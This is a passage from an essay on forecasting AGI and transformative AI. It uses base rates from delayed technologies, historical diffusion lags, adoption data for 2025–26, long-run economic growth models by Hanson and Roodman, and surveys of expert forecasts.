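That example has since weakened. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, three years after Brin's date. By September 2026 it was serving 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 357,000 a week, according to regulators' data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard,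 2026).

Waymo's service still covers a small area. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays Bloomberg's estimates for each metropolitan area. The twelve areas with published figures total more than 3,600 cars and about 3,900 square kilometres, roughly 0.04% of the country's land, though a much larger share of its people live there. In October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Hubbard found that nearly half of the miles its cars drive in California carry no passenger, which adds to its costs.

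Whether self-driving cars came late therefore depends on the promise.

| Promise | Promised for | Outcome by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fusion electricity (Bhabha, 1955) | 1975 | Not arrived |
| Laser ignition (NIF's aim in 2004) | About 2010 | Arrived in 2022 |
| Driverless rides for ordinary people (Brin, 2012) | 2017 | Arrived near Phoenix in 2020, in 14 cities by 2026 |
| Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars (Zimmer, 2016) | 2021 | Not arrived |

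None of these rows can record that a technology will never arrive, because a forecaster can observe only that it has not arrived yet. Statisticians call such a case censored. Leaving out censored cases makes delays look too short, a mistake Kahneman's team would have made if Seymour Fox had mentioned only the finished textbooks. Treating them as permanent failures makes arrival look too unlikely. Individual projects do end for good, as Argo and Cruise did, but driverless cars still arrived because another company kept going. Similarly, the failure of one AI company would not show that AGI was out of reach.

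### How the lists are made

Lists of late technologies leave out the ones that arrived on time, so they can show that a fifty-year delay is possible but not how often one happens.

To learn that, a forecaster has to choose cases without regard to how they turned out. They would pick a year, collect every technology for which a government, company or leading scientist had named a date, and follow all of them, including the ones that everybody later took for granted. The *Time* article on the 1955 conference is a tiny example. Besides Bhabha's prediction, it contains three other fairly firm dates. The first big American nuclear power plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, was due to start in 1957 and did. The Soviet Union said a reactor of 100,000 kilowatts would start within a year, but its first of that size seems to have begun supplying power in 1958, about two years late. Britain planned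 to get 40% of its electricity from nuclear reactors by 1975 and got about a tenth.

Of the four promises, one was kept on time, one was kept after a short delay, one fell far short, and one has gone unmet for half a century. Four cases are too few for a base rate, and a journalist picked them for their news value. But the promise kept on time was for a plant already under construction, and the one that failed worst depended on scientific discoveries that nobody had made. Forecasters mainly disagree about where AGI falls between these two.

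Famous successes are also easy to find. In May 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the decade was out, and NASA did it in July 1969. The Human Genome Project started in 1990 with a target of 2005 and finished in 2003. A list of these successes would be just as biased as a list of delays. Both projects also had steady government backing, and NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget at its peak. Fusion planners asked for that kind of commitment in 1976 and never got it.

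A forecaster who accepts the late cases can still derive different dates for AGI from them. One method is to divide the actual wait by the promised one. Brin's five years became eight, a ratio of 1.6. The National Ignition Facility's six years became eighteen, a ratio of 3. Bhabha's twenty have become at least 71, a ratio of at least 3.5. In 2025 the latest date among the AI company leaders was 2029, four years away. Multiplying those four years by the same ratios gives 2031 to 2039, or later if fusion takes much longer. Adding Bhabha's delay of at least 51 years to 2029 instead gives 2080 or later. The cases don't show whether delays grow in proportion to the promised wait or come in fixed amounts.

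### Whether AI shares the causes of delay

Forecasters may learn more by asking what caused the delays and whether AI faces the same obstacles. Fusion lost its funding partly because a reactor below breakeven produces no net power to sell, so the programme depended on politicians, who lost interest after the energy crisis. AI companies can sell each generation of their systems while they develop the next. This makes a collapse in funding less likely, but one could still happen because investors also finance AI in the expectation of much larger revenues.

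Physical construction slowed fusion more than it has slowed AI. The 1976 plan called for four large tokamaks in sequence, each needing years of construction before anyone could learn from it. AI developers can train a new model in months and run thousands of smaller experiments, so they find out much sooner when an idea fails. The difference is shrinking as the largest training runs start to need new data centres and power supplies. Forecasters tend to underrate construction as an obstacle. The XPT's participants, for example, were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, which depend on building industrial plants.

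Safety approval affects a technology's use more than its capability. Helion needed two licences from Washington state before it could build part of its plant, one for radioactive materials and one for emissions into the air. *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that Helion received them by June 2026. Robotaxi companies need driverless permits in California, but several other states, such as Florida and Tennessee, let them operate without a special safety permit. AI developers can usually release general-purpose software without such a permit, though hospitals, courts and airlines would be slower to hand decisions to it. Safety approval therefore matters when forecasting the wide use of AGI, but forecasts of the first AGI can largely ignore it unless governments start to license the training of AI systems.

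Of the causes of delay, rare situations are the most likely to apply to transformative AI, because self-driving cars are themselves AI systems. A car may handle ordinary traffic for years before it meets a flooded road or a police officer waving it through a red light. Proving that a car is safe also takes a long time. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a robotaxi fleet had the same rate *r*, the chance of no deaths in *N* miles would be e^(−rN), which falls to 5% at about 250 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than eleven years to drive that far.

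Most office work tolerates mistakes better than driving does, since a colleague can correct a bad paragraph before it does any harm. AI systems can therefore be useful, and improve through use, long before they are reliable enough to work alone. The comparison with self-driving cars is stronger for definitions of AGI that allow no exceptions. LEAP's definition requires a system to beat professionals at 90% of tasks, so a system could meet it while still failing in rare situations. The XPT survey asked about AI that fully substitutes for human labour, which would have to handle those situations too.

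## The delay between an invention and its economic effect

Self-driving cars were delayed because they could not yet drive well enough. Electric motors already worked in the 1880s, but American factories gained little from them for almost forty years. People who expect AI to change the economy slowly are usually thinking of this second kind of delay, a diffusion lag.

Economists have studied this lag most closely in general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, give the usual criteria. Such a technology has a lot of room to improve, has many uses, can go into many products and processes, and makes other technologies more valuable. AI easily meets these criteria, but so do many other technologies on economists' lists, including waterwheels, lasers and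 the internet, and David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions. Forecasters mostly compare AI with steam, electricity and computers.

### Steam, electricity and computers

| Technology | First working machine | Half of users or power reached | Visible effect on productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam | 1712 (Newcomen's engine); 1769 (Watt's patent) | 1870, when steam passed water as a source of power for American machinery | After about 1850 in Britain |
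| Electricity | 1882 (Edison's first central power station) | 1919 in American factories, 1920 in urban homes | 1920s |
| Computers | 1945 | 2000 in American homes | About 1995 to 2004 |

The dates for steam overtaking water and for electric light in homes come from Ausubel and Marchetti's *Elektron*. They also found that rural homes reached the halfway point only in 1943. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added little to British productivity before 1830 and had its largest effect about a hundred years after Watt.

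The lag from first machine to visible effect was about a century for steam (from Watt's patent), forty years for electricity and fifty for computers. If AI's lag is counted from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, these figures would put its effect on productivity in the 2120s, the early 2060s and the early 2070s, respectively. The result depends on the starting point, as it did when forecasters counted years of failed research. Counting computers from the first microprocessor in 1971 shortens their lag to 24 years and gives 2046 for AI. Counting AI from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and using electricity's lag gives 1996, which is plainly wrong.

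David and Wright suggest that some inventions on the long lists of general-purpose technologies are really later stages of deeper ones. If AI is a late stage of the computer, much of the slow work is already done, because offices have the machines, networks and digital records that AI systems need. If AI is a new technology, the long delays that followed earlier inventions are better precedents.

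### Why factories gained little at first

Paul David explained the delay in a 1991 study of the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand near the shafts, and the walls had to be strong enough to support the shafts and belts. At first, factory owners who bought electric motors attached them to the same shafts, with each motor driving a group of machines. This "group drive" saved some energy but left the factory's design unchanged.

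The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Factories no longer needed the shafts, so buildings could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers could place machines in the order materials moved through the plant, and repair one department without stopping the others. Rebuilding factories in this way let owners produce more with the same labour and capital.

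David and Wright argue that factory owners were slow to adopt electric drive because they would have lost money by scrapping serviceable steam plants. This is more convincing than Ausubel and Marchetti's view that the resistance was "more mental than economic or technical". Electricity also stayed expensive until large regional power stations brought the price down after about 1914. Investment in new plants boomed in the 1920s, and electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturing output grew more than 5% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it, compared with less than 1% over the previous three decades. This growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

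Electricity was only one cause of the surge in American productivity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to reorganise work. British manufacturers caught up with the Americans in electrification by the end of the 1930s, partly because they could copy existing designs. Yet their productivity growth only rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. Because electricity spread faster in Britain and had a smaller effect, a forecaster cannot treat the forty-year delay or the 5% surge as a property of the technology itself.

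David had compared computers with electric power to explain why American productivity was growing so slowly while offices filled with computers. Computing equipment supplied less than 2% of the services of American business equipment in 1979 and more than 18% by 1992. In the late 1980s, computers had spread about as far as electric power had in factories around 1900. He and Wright thought this showed that it was too early to be disappointed. They also warned that it did not show whether or when productivity would surge, since that depended on decisions that companies and governments had yet to make.

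Computers did eventually bring an economic surge, but the economist Paul Krugman points out that it ended disappointingly early. Forecasters who use computers as their model for AI should therefore allow for the possibility that AI's economic effect will be late, modest and brief.

### How the lag shortened

Three technologies make a very small reference class. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, built a much larger one from 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They measured the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. Records of first use are poor, so they inferred the adoption date from the curve of later use, which bends differently in a country that started recently.

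"An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. The 2008 draft put the average at 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39, so the average is a poor guide to any one technology. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags, while differences between countries explained only 18%. Newer technologies were adopted faster, and this acceleration began long before digital technology.

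Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. Some of their results are:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
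| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

In the fitted trend, the lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, so it halves roughly every 62 years. Extending the trend to a technology invented in 2022 gives a lag of about eight years.

Part of this acceleration comes from limits in the data. The figures end in 2023, so no country in the sample could have taken more than 14 years to adopt 4G, and countries that still lack it are left out. These are censored cases, like promised technologies that have not arrived yet. 4G was also an upgrade to existing networks. Solar power, which needs panels and grid connections, took longer to adopt than cars did.

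The adoption lag also differs from the delay in David's study. The United States had electricity from 1882, with almost no adoption lag, but the economic gains did not come until the 1920s. A technology can now reach every country within months, but a forecaster cannot infer from this how long companies will take to reorganise around it.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect very large effects, but over decades. They separate the invention of new methods, the building of products, early adoption by users, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. Narayanan's World Bank talk on the essay listed what each stage looks like and what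 limits its speed:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps professionals | Gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the tools; safety |
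| Adaptation | Highly personalised products | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work, they examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction for decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old techniques. Newer methods are harder to check before use. For example, the medical-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

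Products improve through use, which takes time even where nobody could get hurt. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, taught itself chess within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars needed over two decades for a similar cycle of practice and improvement because each round had to take place on real roads. Most office work also depends on unwritten knowledge, so a developer may have to repeat the cycle in every industry, and sometimes in every company.

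Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects will arrive slowly however fast the methods improve. A company that received a far better model tomorrow would still have to build products with it, train its staff, and satisfy its regulators and insurers. Whether new models disappoint or impress is therefore not evidence for or against their view, as they wrote in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. This makes the argument robust, but it also means that very few observations of AI systems could count against it. Evidence against it would have to concern adoption and its effects.

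### Where AI may differ from the dynamo

One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be right, but unlike three other objections, it does not help a forecaster estimate how long the lag will be.

Software spreads faster than machinery. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and eventually put up a new building, while a company today can give all its staff access to a new model overnight. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because people can have access to a tool without using it. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users tried one on a given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose the thinking model automatically, so users didn't have to learn anything. Product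 design can overcome users' habits in this way, but it cannot change a law or a hospital's liability.

AI may also help with its own adoption. People had to redesign factories around the dynamo, whereas a capable AI system could itself convert old records, write the software that connects it to a company's systems, and train the staff. If it could do a whole job as a remote contractor does, the employer might need little reorganisation. New companies could also start with AI and have no old plant to protect. This objection is stronger for more capable systems and has little force for one that only drafts emails. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the remaining bottlenecks are outside the technology, citing air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve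 themselves. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, considers self-improvement the main point of disagreement.

The last objection is that a laboratory can build AGI whether or not anyone uses it. Edison's generators worked in 1882, so a forecast of when electric power would work should not have been based on when factories adopted it in the 1920s. Narayanan partly disagrees. In his World Bank talk he said that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said in an interview that he expected AGI only after people had used AI extensively in the real world. On this view, slow adoption would also delay AGI.

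How far this is true probably depends on the work. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians did not need to spend decades adopting AI first, because a proof can be checked without putting it to use. Programming is similar to a lesser degree, since a program that passes its tests may still not do what its users need. Narayanan's argument is strongest for work such as managing a hospital ward or negotiating a contract, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. An AGI definition that covers nearly all cognitive work includes plenty of both kinds of work. Narayanan also said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025–26 would significantly change his assessment, and the agents on sale in late 2026 come much closer to that than anything available when he said it.

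### Adoption and its effects in 2025 and 2026

Generative AI gained users very quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million within about two months of its release, and more than a billion people now use AI. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 40% of American adults used generative AI, whereas 20% had used personal computers three years after they went on sale. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a PC cost far more than a free chatbot, and that most people used AI only occasionally. In the survey behind the 40% figure, AI was used for an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

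The share of working hours that AI assists is the better measure, and it is growing. Murphy and colleagues cite a later version of that research, which put the share between 1.6% and 6.6% in November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Todd gives 5.7% for the end of 2025, when most forecasters on the LEAP panel had expected 4%. If the share kept growing at that pace, about 35% a year, AI would assist half of all working hours by about 2033. This projection is weak because it rests on two survey estimates, and adoption usually slows before it reaches everyone. LEAP's median expert expected 18% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%.

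AI revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and according to Todd they passed $100 billion in July. Anthropic's annualized revenue alone was about $65 billion in September, when *AI 2027* had the largest AI company at $38 billion. This revenue shows that customers value the products, and it is evidence against the view that AI would spread as slowly as electric motors did. It is still small relative to the economy, since $100 billion is about 0.3% of American output and some of the revenue comes from abroad.

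Productivity has hardly moved because AI still assists only a small share of working hours. The researchers who estimated that share at 0.5% to 3.5% thought AI raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, or a quarter of a point for every 1% of hours. At that ratio, the rise from 4.1% to 5.7% of hours would have added 0.4 points in about a year, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. If the share reached 18% by the end of 2030, the gain would be about 0.6 points a year, roughly half the extra growth in the United States during the computer boom. Even if AI assisted every working hour, the same ratio would give a one-time gain of 25%, spread over the years it took to get there. An acceleration on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would therefore need AI systems that do the work themselves, or that help with it far more than those of 2024 did.

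Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on output or employment. Murphy and colleagues also describe its overall effect on jobs as small, though some evidence suggests that companies are hiring fewer beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI. They cite the economist Jason Furman's estimate that the AI boom accounted for about half of American growth in the first half of 2025. That growth came from spending on data centres and equipment, which would have raised output that year even if nobody had found a use for them.

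These figures fit both Narayanan and Kapoor's account and a much faster one. Under either, the first few years would bring many users and a small effect on productivity. If AI's share of working hours passes 20% or 30%, whether productivity jumps or stays flat would distinguish the two accounts.

### Which dates the lag can move

The definition of AGI determines whether the diffusion lag should delay a forecast. LEAP's definition requires AGI to be on sale but doesn't require customers to reorganise around it, so the years that factories spent rebuilding have no bearing on the date. The lag does apply to transformative AI. The XPT survey's definition covers both cases, and cheap substitutes for human labour could exist years before they changed the world.

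Some people define AGI as a system that can do every economically valuable task. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this set of tasks keeps changing, because automating a task makes it cheap and people turn to work that machines can't yet do. Under that definition, a slow economic response pushes AGI later, perhaps indefinitely. But this delay comes from tying the definition to the labour market, and the same machine would count as AGI under LEAP's wording.

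If a forecaster accepts the superforecasters' median of 2047 for AGI as LEAP defines it, and expects the economic effect to take another 10 to 40 years, the date for transformation is 2057 to 2087. The AGI date stays at 2047, because adding the lag there too would count it twice. The AGI date should include only the part of the lag that developers need to learn from real use, which may be long for some occupations and close to zero for mathematics.

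The delay weakens a common argument against an early date for AGI, that AI can't be close to human ability because productivity has barely changed. In 1900 American factories had shown almost no gain from electricity, even though electric motors worked well. If AI's effects come as late as electricity's did, productivity statistics for 2026 would look much the same whether AGI were three or thirty years away.

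## Economic growth rates as a base rate

Some forecasters define transformative AI only by how fast the economy grows. In the XPT's later survey, it meant any scenario in which world output in some year exceeds the highest output of any earlier year by more than 15%. Economists already estimate world output, so nobody has to judge whether a machine matches a professional. Because the comparison is with the highest earlier year, an ordinary recovery from a slump doesn't count. The definition doesn't mention AI, so a boom with another cause would also qualify.

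An economy growing 15% a year doubles in five years. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year, and its best years since 1950 reached about 7%. If growth keeps its post-1950 average and year-to-year variation, 15% is more than five standard deviations above the average. A forecaster who uses modern history as the reference class should put the chance of 15% growth near zero.

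The superforecasters in the XPT came close to that. Hadshar gives these median probabilities of a year with more than 15% growth:

| Group | By 2100, tournament | By 2100, later survey | By 2070, later survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 2.75% | 3% | 3.8% |
| All experts | 19% | 10% | 16% |
| AI experts only | 25% | 5% | 15% |

The tournament figure for all experts falls to 16.9% among the ten who also took the survey, and the 25% comes from only five AI experts. The survey answers contradict one another because they give the event a higher probability by 2070 than by 2100. The 2070 question called the event transformative AI, while the 2100 question asked only about output. Perhaps people thought about AI when they saw that name and otherwise thought about growth statistics.

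Superforecasters in the tournament also gave a median 74.8% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. If growth this fast requires AGI, the two medians imply only about a 4% chance of such growth by 2100 if AGI arrives by then. Their low growth forecast is therefore not a reason to expect AGI late.

### Hanson's growth modes

Modern growth looks normal only because the record is short. The economist Robin Hanson tried to describe the whole of it. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used estimates of world output going back two million years, most of which the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from population figures. Hanson assumed that output comes from a few "modes", each growing at its own constant rate. A faster mode starts out tiny and eventually dominates. He then searched for the rates and dates that best fitted the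 estimates, and preferred this version:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | (not comparable) |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

He treated the earlier speed-ups as samples to forecast the next mode. Dividing 6.3 years by 144 gives a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, and dividing by 246 gives 1.3 weeks. An alternative version adds up four modes, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Its next mode would double output every four years, every year or every few weeks, depending on which earlier speed-up it resembled. Even a four-year doubling time means 19% annual growth, above the 15% threshold.

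The model is much less precise about when this would happen. Hanson assumed that output grows by a similar factor in each mode, which put the next transition in 1963, 2032 or 2066 in the four-mode version, and in 1976 or 1996 in the version he preferred. Adding the evolution of animal brains as an earlier mode gave 2072.

Hanson also refitted both versions using only data up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the dominance of industry at 2060. He concluded that the model's growth rates are more reliable than its dates. The preferred version has also overestimated later growth. Its growth rate is the average of two modes' rates when they contribute equally, which implies nearly 6% a year around 2020.

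### Roodman's curve

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaced the separate modes with one rule and presented the result as an outside view in Kahneman and Tversky's sense. In its simplest form the rule is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where *Y* is world output and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, growth is steady. If *B* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. Economists have a good explanation for why it might, because any number of people can use an idea once somebody has it. A larger economy has more people looking for ideas and more people who benefit from each one.

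Roodman added random shocks, such as epidemics, so that actual history became one of many paths the economy could have taken. He then found the constants that made the actual path most probable. With estimates from 10,000 BC onward, *B* was 0.55. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so the next doubling takes 68% as long.

The last doubling of output took 19 years. If doubling times kept shrinking by the same proportion, the next four would take about 13, 9, 6 and 4 years, and growth would pass 15% a year around 2050. All future doublings together would take only 41 years, so output would become infinite in 2060. The median date in Roodman's fitted model is earlier, 2047, probably because the model predicts faster growth today than the economy actually has. His other choices of data gave medians from 2041 to 2060. According to Davidson's *Some thoughts on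 David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043.

Output can't become infinite, and Roodman doesn't claim it will. He suggests that it may increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy may collapse after destroying something it depends on. If the model is right, the chance that output never explodes is about 10^−69, so a forecaster also needs to estimate how likely the model is to be right.

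One curve of this kind has already failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to 2,000 years of world population data, and it gave an infinite population on 13 November 2026. On that date, the world had a little over eight billion people, and its population was growing by less than 1% a year.

### Why the acceleration stopped

Davidson's argument that explosive growth is possible this century starts from why the population curve failed. For most of history, extra output supported a larger population, which produced more ideas and raised output again. Then families in richer countries began having fewer children. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

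Davidson finds growth models most plausible when they assume that new ideas become harder to find. In these models, the population must grow just to keep economic growth steady, so it isn't surprising that growth has not accelerated since about 1880. But the same models predict acceleration if more output again leads to more people. AI systems that could do the work of researchers and other workers would have the same effect, because companies could spend their revenue on computers to run more of them. Hanson describes past growth as a series of jumps and Roodman describes it as a smooth curve, but Davidson's argument works with either, since growth has sped up before in both.

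If he is right, the last 150 years are a good reference class only while spending more money can't increase the supply of workers. Much then depends on whether AI can replace human labour or only assist it.

The weak growth of recent decades is still a problem for anyone extrapolating the long record. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* concludes that the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend. World output grew about 5% a year in the 1960s and more slowly in every decade since. In an article for Open Philanthropy, Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. That is a reason not to assume that the slowdown is permanent, but it doesn't help predict when it might end.

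### Poor data and few transitions

The ancient figures are also very uncertain. Roodman uses error ranges of 75% either way for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Output doubled about once every 900 years during the farming era, so an error of a factor of two in the year 1 figure could hide or falsely add about 900 years of growth. Hanson concedes in his Overcoming Bias post *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

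Roodman filled gaps in the data on income per person before 1500 by assuming that it rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans became richer after the Black Death reduced the population. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel's critique of the case for accelerating growth, Roodman agreed that with such bad data elaborate mathematics may be no better than informal argument. He still thought it important to understand how a rigorous model differs from drawing a curve and calling its distance from the data "error", because any curve can be made to fit that way.

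There are also very few transitions to count. A forecaster who counts the farming and industrial revolutions as two transitions in 10,000 years gets a rate of 1 in 5,000 a year, which implies a 1.5% chance of another in the 74 years from the end of 2026 to 2100. If farming began just before that 10,000-year window, only one transition counts and the chance is 0.7%.

But the gaps between transitions have been shrinking. Roodman dates language to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. If language was the transition before farming, the gap between them was up to 40,000 years. The gap from farming to industry was about 9,750 years, a quarter as long. If the next gap shrinks by the same factor, the average wait would be 2,400 years and the chance of another transition by 2100 would be about 3%.

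Hanson's dates give a very different answer, because his hunting mode lasted 300 times as long as farming. If the gap shrank 300-fold again, the average wait after the industrial revolution would be only 22 years. With a yearly chance of 1 in 22, the chance of going 250 years without another transition is about 1 in 100,000, so that forecast has already failed.

A forecaster could instead count doublings of output. Output doubled about eight times during each of Hanson's hunting and farming modes. At 3% growth, it will double about three more times by 2100. If each doubling carries a 1 in 8 chance of a transition to a new growth mode, the chance of a transition by 2100 is roughly one-third.

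| Assumption | Chance of a transition | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One transition in 10,000 years | 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.7% |
| Two transitions in 10,000 years | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1.5% |
| Gap shrinks fourfold again | 1 in 2,400 a year | 3% |
| Gap shrinks 300-fold again | 1 in 22 a year | 97% (already refuted) |
| One transition per eight doublings of output | 1 in 8 per doubling | 34% |

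The superforecasters' 3% and a figure ten times higher are both reasonable readings of this record, because two gaps are too few to tell whether to count years or doublings.

### Bottlenecks

Economists who doubt explosive growth usually point to tasks that AI can't do. Suppose every product needs many tasks, none of which can replace another, and AI does 90% of the work at no cost. If all workers moved to the remaining 10%, output could rise tenfold, but then it would stop rising. A tenfold rise over twenty years is 12% growth a year, and over ten years it is 26%. If AI did only half of the work, output could only double, which is 7% a year over ten years. A decade of 15% growth would require AI to take over about three quarters of all work and companies to adopt it unusually fast.

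The counterargument is that the bottleneck shrinks as AI improves. Under LEAP's definition, which covers only non-physical work, AGI could exist while building, nursing and transport still limited growth. AI that replaced all labour, as in the XPT survey's definition, would still leave growth limited by factors such as energy, land and regulation. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reviews both sides. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. Daron Acemoglu, who thinks most tasks within AI's reach are of low value or not yet reliably automatable, estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term.

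### Forecasts for fast AI progress

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters, as well as members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for forecasts of American growth, first without conditions and then assuming a "rapid" scenario. In that scenario, AI by 2030 surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. Economists gave it a 14% chance and superforecasters 12.6%. The median growth forecasts were:

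| Group | 2025–29, no condition | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, no condition | 2045–49, rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |

The median superforecaster expected that even two decades after AI overtook people at most work, growth would be similar to the 1951–73 average of 4.06%. The superforecasters' median 90th-percentile forecast was 7%, less than half the XPT's threshold. These forecasts cover one rich country, and catch-up by poorer ones could make world growth faster.

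Superforecasters were the only group to cite past growth more than any other reason. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that several economists also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. They were also relying on the modern base rate, but for a scenario in which machines can do most of the work, which was not the case in any year of the reference class.

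Some forecasters who looked at history reached high growth estimates. One superforecaster used America's 5.3% growth rate from 1949 to 1969 as the model for slow AI progress by 2050, then doubled it for the rapid scenario. The superforecaster who writes the blog Bayesian Investor gave rapid progress a 49% chance and expected American output to grow 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy about 260 times larger.

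*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the wide range of published growth forecasts largely to AI researchers expecting AGI while most economists don't. But Karger and colleagues found that the experts they surveyed disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they expected different economic effects from highly capable AI, and much less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. Better evidence about how soon AGI will arrive would therefore leave most of their disagreement in place.

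## How well technologists have predicted breakthroughs in their own fields

Several XPT teams dated AGI later than AI researchers did because they thought experts in every field are too optimistic about how fast their field will develop. If so, a forecaster can correct an expert's date by adding a delay. But in the best-known stories about inventors and physicists, the expert made the opposite error and thought something was far off or impossible shortly before somebody did it.

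### Wright, Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

In August 1901, more than two years before they flew in December 1903, Wilbur and Orville Wright left their camp in North Carolina discouraged. They had glided 389 feet, and the engineer Octave Chanute told them that nobody had ever done better, but their glider had far less lift than the published tables implied. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* includes a November 1908 speech in Paris in which Wilbur said he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. In a written account quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, he recalled predicting that men would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime". Orville later remembered him saying "not within a thousand years".

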